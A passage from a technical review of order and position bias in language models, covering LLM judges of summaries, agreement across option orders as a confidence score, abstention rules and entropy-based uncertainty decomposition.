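| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 30% |
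| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 46% | 42% | 1% | 0.1% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27% | 13% | 26% | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 49% | 32% | 25% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25% | 14% | 24% | 8% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 24% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53% | 70% | 0.1% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 33% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 31% |

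Complete reversals from one summary to the other became less common in seven of the eight settings. But the judges often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. Disagreement of either kind between the orders rose in six settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27% to 39%.

The last column is a better test of indifference. If the judges had flipped because they were undecided, they should have answered "equal" mainly on the flipped pairs, leaving few flips among the rest. But the flip rate among the remaining pairs was only 2 to 6 points lower than in the forced choice in six settings, and it was higher in the other two. The judges answered "equal" on consistent pairs almost as readily as on flipped ones, so the flips look more like a bias from answer order than a sign of indecision.

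DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered "equal", so it may have picked a summary even when it was undecided. With the article first, offering "equal" also raised the share of its verdicts that went to the first summary from 76% to 84%. Depending on the judge and layout, 10% to 24% of the verdicts that picked a summary under both prompts switched to the other summary. By Zarei and colleagues' estimate of noise, only three of the eight changes in complete reversals are large enough to interpret: GPT-5-mini's reversals fell with both layouts, and DeepSeek's rose with the article first.

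### Judging by criteria, with reflection

The results were more favorable to indifference when Zarei and colleagues asked about four qualities separately: whether a summary agreed with the article, how much important information it kept, how well it was organized, and how fluent it was. They also tested a reflection step, in which the judge first analyzed each summary separately, without naming a winner, and then, with both analyses in its prompt, compared the summaries. The judge saw the same analyses for both orders of the summaries.

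The table gives total disagreement between the orders, including cases where the judge answered "equal" in only one of them.

| Judge and layout | Neither | "Equal" only | Reflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 74% | 45% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 82% | 61% | 63% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 40% | 32% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 50% | 53% | 35% | 28% |
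| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 33% | 19% | 41% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 34% | 22% | 39% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 40% | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 38% | 48% | 31% | 13% |

The "equal" answer by itself reduced disagreement in six settings, and reflection by itself reduced it in five. Together they reduced it by 44% to 65% in every setting, but between 11% and 36% of comparisons still depended on the order.

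Most of this improvement came from judges answering "equal" instead of choosing a winner. With both changes, they answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. With the article first, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same winner in both orders on 67% of comparisons with neither change and on 25% with both. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no disagreement between orders, so lower disagreement doesn't show that a judge has become better. Zarei and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human preferences.

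For two judges, though, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 after reflection, allowing "equal" reduced flips proportionally more than consistent choices. It cut flips by 86% to 94% and consistent choices by about 60%. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on about 40% of forced choices. When it could answer "equal", it flipped on about 10% of the comparisons where it picked a summary both times. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 45% to 21% with the article first and from 31% to 7% with the summaries first. This suggests that many of these judges' forced flips came from indecision, but that many of their consistent choices did too.

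GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, still flipped on between 42% and 51% of the pairs on which it picked a summary both times, even with reflection and an "equal" answer available. For GPT-5-mini with the summaries first, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. Both judges could express indifference by answering "equal", but they still followed position on many of the pairs where they didn't.

Disagreement also differed greatly by criterion. With both changes, the median across the eight settings was 43% for important information and 4% for fluency. In both orders, the judges usually called the two summaries equally fluent. They picked a winner much more often on information, where the summaries contained different facts, and order most often changed the verdict on that criterion. A judge may detect such differences but have no consistent way to weigh one fact against another.

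Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency on their hard pairs by about 16%. They conclude that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. Such a judge could change its verdict even if it knew everything it needed to know about the texts.

### How much an "equal" answer reveals

How often a judge answers "equal" depends heavily on the question. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal" when asked which summary it preferred overall, but it did in about 64% of its answers about separate criteria after reflection, even though it was instructed to use ties sparingly in those comparisons. GPT-OSS-120b also called summaries equal less often as its reasoning effort increased, in 12.7% of its overall verdicts at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high.

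A model that gives two answers the same score can still favor one when it compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and its scores tied on 60% of 7,000 pairs, largely because it used only about 20 different numbers. When it compared the same answers directly and could declare a tie, it declared one on only 3.9% of pairs. On 3,662 pairs with tied scores but a known better answer, its direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate.

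"Equal" answers can also change when the order does. In Zarei and colleagues' test of overall preference, three judges answered "equal" at least once on 1,643 pairs, counting each layout separately, but in both orders on only 404 of them. Those 404 are about twice as many as expected if each judge gave its "equal" answers at random, so the answers carry some information. The texts in those pairs were also more similar than in pairs where the judge picked a summary both times, with an average similarity score of 0.893 compared with 0.865. That difference is small but over three times the difference between flipped and consistent pairs.

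After reflection, the judges answered "equal" in both orders in between 66% and 88% of the comparisons where they answered "equal" in at least one. This was an improvement partly because "equal" had become such a common answer.

### People who could toss a coin

People are also inconsistent about when they are indifferent. In *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024), 113 people tried to pick the longer of two lines. They earned more for longer lines and knew that the two were never equal. Each person saw each of 12 pairs ten times. In half of those trials they had to pick a line, and in the other half they could let a computer decide by tossing a coin.

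For the closest pair, 240 and 239 pixels, people who had to choose picked the longer line 49.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They used the coin on only 19% of the trials where it was available. One person used it all five times for that pair, and 55 never used it.

People mostly used the coin in place of guessing. Across all the pairs, they picked the longer line on 5,167 of 6,780 trials when they had to choose and on 4,708 when the coin was available. They used the coin 842 times. If having the coin changed nothing else, they would have been right on about 459 (55%) of those trials without it, with a margin of error of around 11 points.

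The instability of the judges' "equal" answers therefore doesn't make them meaningless. Among pairs of trials in which a person saw the same two lines and used the coin at least once, they used it both times in about 16%. The corresponding figure for the judges' overall preferences was 25%, even though their two answers came from opposite orders. If impressions vary from one occasion to the next, they would sometimes fall inside an undecided zone and sometimes outside it. That could explain some of the changes in GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, but hardly those in GPT-4o-mini, which nearly always repeated its answer when the prompt stayed the same.

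Even for people, the choice to toss a coin reflected more than their perception of the lines. People who were more risk-averse, or who believed the coin tended to favor others, tossed it more often. People also tossed it about two percentage points more often when the longer line was on the right.

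## Agreement across orders as a confidence score

If a model picks the same option in eight of ten orders, reporting 80% confidence in that option is correct only if about 80% of such answers are right. A score that only ranks right answers above wrong ones is still enough for someone who has time to check just a few answers.

### Whether 80% agreement means 80% accuracy

A model that guesses at random looks fairly confident by this measure. If it picks one of four options at random in each of four rotations, there are 256 equally likely outcomes. The most popular option gets all four votes in 4 outcomes, three votes in 48 outcomes, two votes in 180 outcomes and one vote in 24 outcomes. On average, the most popular option gets 53% of the votes but is right only 25% of the time.

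If a model always picks the first option, its answers reflect just as little knowledge, but their agreement is perfectly calibrated. Over four rotations of a four-option question, it picks each option once, so agreement is 25%, and breaking the tie at random gives the right answer 25% of the time. If a model favors a wrong answer strongly enough to outweigh its position bias, agreement on that answer is 100%.

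A given level of agreement therefore means different things for different models. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* tested four open models on 451 exam questions from a biological psychology course, showing each question's three options in all six orders. It reports how often each model chose the same answer in all six, separately for questions it got right and wrong. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

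| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Right otherwise | AUROC of unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 52% | 89% | 57% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 65% | 88% | 53% | 0.72 |
| Yi 34B | 84% | 49% | 97% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 90% | 94% | 56% | 0.69 |

Between 3% and 12% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so agreement can't be read directly as the probability that an answer is right. For JEV on the harder biosecurity questions, 21% of the unanimous answers over four rotations were wrong. Unanimity worked moderately well for ranking answers in all four models. It worked least well for Llama 3 70B, the most accurate model, because 57% of its wrong answers were unanimous.

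Yi 34B changed its answer on the most questions, but its unanimous answers were the most reliable. A strong position bias could explain this, because only a strong preference would then produce the same answer in all six orders. It would also explain why order often changed Yi's answer even when the model favored the right option on average. On the questions where its answer changed, the option with the highest average probability was right 72% of the time.

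*Are You Doubtful?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) extended this work to nine open models and three exams, with ten random orders for questions with more than three options. The table covers 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, most of them with six or seven options. Average agreement is the share of orders in which a model picked its final answer, and average probability is the mean probability it gave that answer across the orders. Both averages combine figures that the paper reports separately for right and wrong answers.

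| Model | Accuracy | Average agreement | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 69% | 61% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 57% | 78% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 59% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 92% | 81% |

Agreement was higher than accuracy for eight of the nine models, by 3 to 21 points. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than this gap, so for Qwen2.5 3B it was at least 0.21. A model with a small gap can still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

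A developer could correct for this by using questions with known answers to measure how often a particular model's answer is right when it gets eight votes out of ten. The correction might no longer be accurate after further training. For example, retraining Laya with shuffled options made its answers to the Tamil questions far more consistent but hardly more accurate.

### Comparisons with other confidence scores

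The most direct test, in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions with the answers in eight orders. Agreement across orders had an AUROC of 0.70 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 1.7 billion. The probability of the top answer in a single order did nearly as well, with 0.69 and 0.78. Differences this small could be chance, and measuring agreement requires several times as many calls. Anyone who can read a model's output probabilities would gain little from also measuring agreement, at least with these two models.

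Averaging the probabilities over four rotations improved calibration. For a version of the smaller model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which had a strong bias toward certain positions, averaging reduced calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. Averaging usually makes the probabilities less extreme, which helps an overconfident model but would make an underconfident one worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave its answers to the medical questions an average probability of only 34% over ten orders, but 63% of those answers were right.

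Results from a single order can also predict how often a model flips on a whole benchmark. Goliakova and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct answer accounted for 89% of the variation in the flip rate over all possible orders, and that adding more orders didn't improve this. Average accuracy accounted for 88%, but the entropy of the model's probabilities accounted for only 60%. Entropy is the closest of the three to a measure of uncertainty, because it is the only one that doesn't use the answer key. But each data point is one model on one task, so these correlations may mostly reflect better models flipping less, and they don't measure uncertainty on individual questions.

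No published study seems to have compared order agreement with repeated sampling, rephrasing and stated confidence on the same questions, and most comparisons leave out order agreement. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement between repeated answers beat both stated confidence and a score based on the probability the model assigned to its own text, with the best calibration error and AUROC on every dataset for both models tested.

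Ding found a less clear result with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement between repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. But stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable.

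Order agreement may not do as well as repeated sampling, because reordering also reveals order effects. On the harder biosecurity questions, JEV changed its answer about four times as often over four rotations as over four identical calls, so order agreement would flag about four times as many answers as doubtful. It would have the better AUROC only if the extra flagged answers were mostly wrong.

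Some methods combine the two sources of variation. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that answers a medical question several times, shuffling the options each time, and then takes a vote. Other researchers have built ensembles from rephrased prompts and reordered options to improve calibration. These methods may work well, but a gain from the combination doesn't show how much reordering contributed.

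Stated confidence can change with the order of the options. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) asked 1,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro in two orders, took five samples of each, and subtracted the variation between samples. The original model's stated confidence barely changed between orders, but only because it was near 90% for almost every answer.

Asking a model to state a probability can also lose information that its output probabilities contain. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, had a model classify 200 short market commentaries using each kind of probability. The label favored by the output probabilities matched the reference label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the stated probabilities.

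### Predicting which exam questions students find hard

Teachers would like to know how hard a question is before giving it to students. The two exam studies tested whether a model's uncertainty could predict a question's difficulty, using order sensitivity and output probabilities as alternative measures of that uncertainty.

Their order measure is the share of orders in which the model picks the correct answer. It therefore requires the answer key and measures something closer to accuracy than to uncertainty. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores zero, just like one that keeps switching between wrong options. The probability measure is the average probability of the correct answer, so it has the same limitation.

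In the first study, both measures had only weak rank correlations with the share of students who chose the correct answer. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.25 for the order measure and 0.23 for the probability measure. A slightly different instruction lowered them to 0.20 and 0.19. The correlation between the two measures was 0.98 for Llama 3 8B, so reordering added almost no information for that model, but it was 0.63 for Llama 3 70B, which rarely changed its answer.

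In the second study, Zotos and colleagues trained a program to predict the share of students who answered correctly. They used 819 questions on biological psychology, the 667 medical questions and 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. The table shows the typical prediction error on questions held out from training. For predictions that use the question text, it shows the error from the better of two ways of encoding that text.

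| Prediction based on | Psychology | Medicine | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same average for every question | 0.167 | 0.311 | 0.183 |
| Order measure | 0.154 | 0.316 | 0.179 |
| Probability measure | 0.147 | 0.304 | 0.177 |
| Both measures | 0.146 | 0.303 | 0.175 |
| Text only | 0.148 | 0.307 | 0.184 |
| Text and both measures | 0.136 | 0.286 | 0.165 |

The probability measure did better than the order measure on all three exams. On the medical questions, the order measure did worse than predicting the average every time. One likely reason is that the order measure is coarse. With ten orders, it can take only eleven values, and a strong model gets the top value on most questions.

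The probability measure wasn't always better. When Zotos and colleagues used compressed versions of the models and added the text of the question, the order measure gave the lowest error of any combination on the psychology questions, 0.131 against 0.137 for the probability measure. Neither result is much evidence about the model's own uncertainty, because students and models can find different questions hard.

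### Declining to answer

A confidence score can also help decide when a model should abstain, or decline to answer. The simplest rule based on reordering is to answer only if the model chooses the same answer in every order. On the 451 psychology questions, Llama 3 8B would then answer 65% of them, and its accuracy would rise from 76% on all the questions to 88% on those it answered. Llama 3 70B would answer 90%, and its accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%.

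*A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) replaces this rule with a statistical model. The researchers record a language model's score for each option under each order, and describe how the scores vary with a mixture of bell curves. They use the mixture to estimate the probability that most orders would select a given option, and the probability that the orders would be inconsistent. The method withholds an answer if the probability of inconsistency is too high. Fitting the curves requires no correct answers, so hospitals or companies could use the method on questions that nobody has labeled.

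The researchers tested it with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-4. On the medical datasets, they report that it beat two existing methods for abstention. It answered multiple-choice questions only about as accurately as other methods, so the benefit came from choosing which questions to skip.

Their code compares the method with six simpler rules, including the top probability in one order, the average top probability over all orders, and full agreement. It uses the model's scores directly, so random sampling doesn't affect the comparison. The code measures each rule by its accuracy on the questions answered and by how well its refusals match the model's errors. Accuracy alone isn't enough because a rule could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and skipping the rest.

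### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

Agreement counts votes and ignores how close each one was. With output probabilities, we can use entropy instead, which is zero when one option has all the probability and, for two options, reaches one bit at 50–50:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a model answers in several orders, the entropy of its average probability splits exactly into two parts:

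entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement between orders

The average entropy measures how unsure the model looks within a single order. The disagreement (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero if every order gives the same probabilities. Suppose X has a probability of 0.92 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. The average probability is 0.55, which gives a total entropy of 0.99 bits. The two orders have entropies of 0.40 and 0.68 bits, which average 0.54, so the other 0.45 bits are disagreement. If X had a probability of 0.55 in both orders, the total entropy would be the same, but none of it would be disagreement.

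The first row of the table shows this pair. The second row shows a model with a stronger preference and a stronger position bias. The last column gives the entropy of each preference under the order-term model, with the effect of order removed.

| P(X) when first | P(X) when second | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement | Entropy without the order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
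| 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Neither entropy matches the last column. The entropy of the average is too high, because position bias pulls the average toward one half. The average entropy is too low in both rows, because the same bias makes the model look more certain within each order. The split shows that order matters, but subtracting the disagreement doesn't give the model's real uncertainty.

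Researchers often call the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, but that name comes from a different kind of average, taken over models drawn from a Bayesian posterior distribution. The posterior gives more weight to models that fit the training data better. If these models make different predictions, the training data don't determine which of them is right. More data would bring their predictions closer together, so their disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge.

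The same model, with the same weights, answers every ordering of a prompt, so disagreement among the answers measures only how much they depend on the order. More knowledge might not reduce this disagreement. The tree attention tested by Liu and colleagues reduced it to zero without adding to the model's knowledge.

Small changes to a model's weights come closer to sampling several models, although the resulting models aren't draws from a posterior. *Bits or permutations?* made two copies of the smaller Qwen3 model with different random noise in the weights. The copies mostly flipped on different questions, with a correlation of 0.15. The noise lowered accuracy from 49% to between 33% and 39%, so it probably damaged what the model knew. Compressing the larger model's weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy by only 6 points, and the compressed model's flips had a correlation of 0.64 with the original's.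 Either a stable lack of knowledge or a position bias shared by both versions would produce such a correlation.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early study, measured the two parts of the entropy separately without calling either one epistemic. The researchers gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. About half had a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. The others were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. The researchers estimated the probability of each action by sampling the models' answers to six versions of each question.

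They define consistency as one minus the disagreement term. With entropy in bits and the six versions weighted equally, the entropy of the average therefore equals the average entropy plus one minus consistency. Most models were fairly certain in the clear scenarios and uncertain in the dilemmas. Some also looked uncertain in the clear scenarios, either because their answers changed with the form of the question or because they were uncertain whatever the form. The entropy of the average alone could not have distinguished these two cases.

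Scherrer and colleagues note that a model is hard to interpret when it has low entropy on each version of a question but low consistency across versions, because it seems to hold definite beliefs that depend on how the question is asked. Their six versions of each question combine three wordings with two orders of the actions, so their consistency score doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

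### Testing against a known probability

An answer key shows which option is right, but not how unsure a well-informed reader should be. Dixon therefore constructed 520 scenarios in which the evidence determines the exact probability of each of three states. Two small OpenAI models assigned probabilities to the three corresponding answers, with five measurements per scenario.

The entropy of the models' raw probabilities had almost no correlation (−0.001) with the entropy of the exact ones. Dixon then used 240 of the scenarios to fit a correction that shifts and rescales the log-odds between the answers. On new scenarios, the entropy of the corrected probabilities had a correlation of 0.74 with the exact entropy. The raw probabilities therefore contained information about uncertainty that their entropy didn't reflect. A constant bias toward one answer could be part of the reason, since it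 adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which the correction can remove.

Repeating the prompt would not have helped much, because the models were mostly wrong in the same way each time. Variation between the five measurements made up less than 2% of the squared error that remained after the correction.

Dixon also put the evidence before the definitions of the states in the prompt. The estimated probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 71% of cases for one model and 81% for the other, compared with 94% and 100% when only the wording changed. These figures come from only 24 scenarios with two repeats each. They also don't measure agreement across option orders, because the options stayed in the same order.

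The same design could test it directly. Suppose two machines, X and Y, make equal numbers of parts, and 40% of X's parts are blue but only 10% of Y's. A blue part then has an 80% chance of having come from X. Changing only the 40% to 15% lowers that chance to 60%. An experimenter could ask which machine made the part, listing X and Y in both orders and repeating each order several times. The test is whether the two orders disagree more often as the exact probability approaches 50%. Varying the wording while keeping the probability fixed would show how much the disagreement varies for other reasons.

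If the question asks which machine the part more likely came from, the right answer is X in both versions, so a model that works out the odds correctly should choose X in every order. Its agreement would be 100% on both versions, rather than 80% on the first and 60% on the second, even though the origin of the part remained uncertain. A model that changed its answer with the order on the 60% version would be having trouble working out which machine is more likely, which is a different uncertainty from the 40% chance that the part came from Y.
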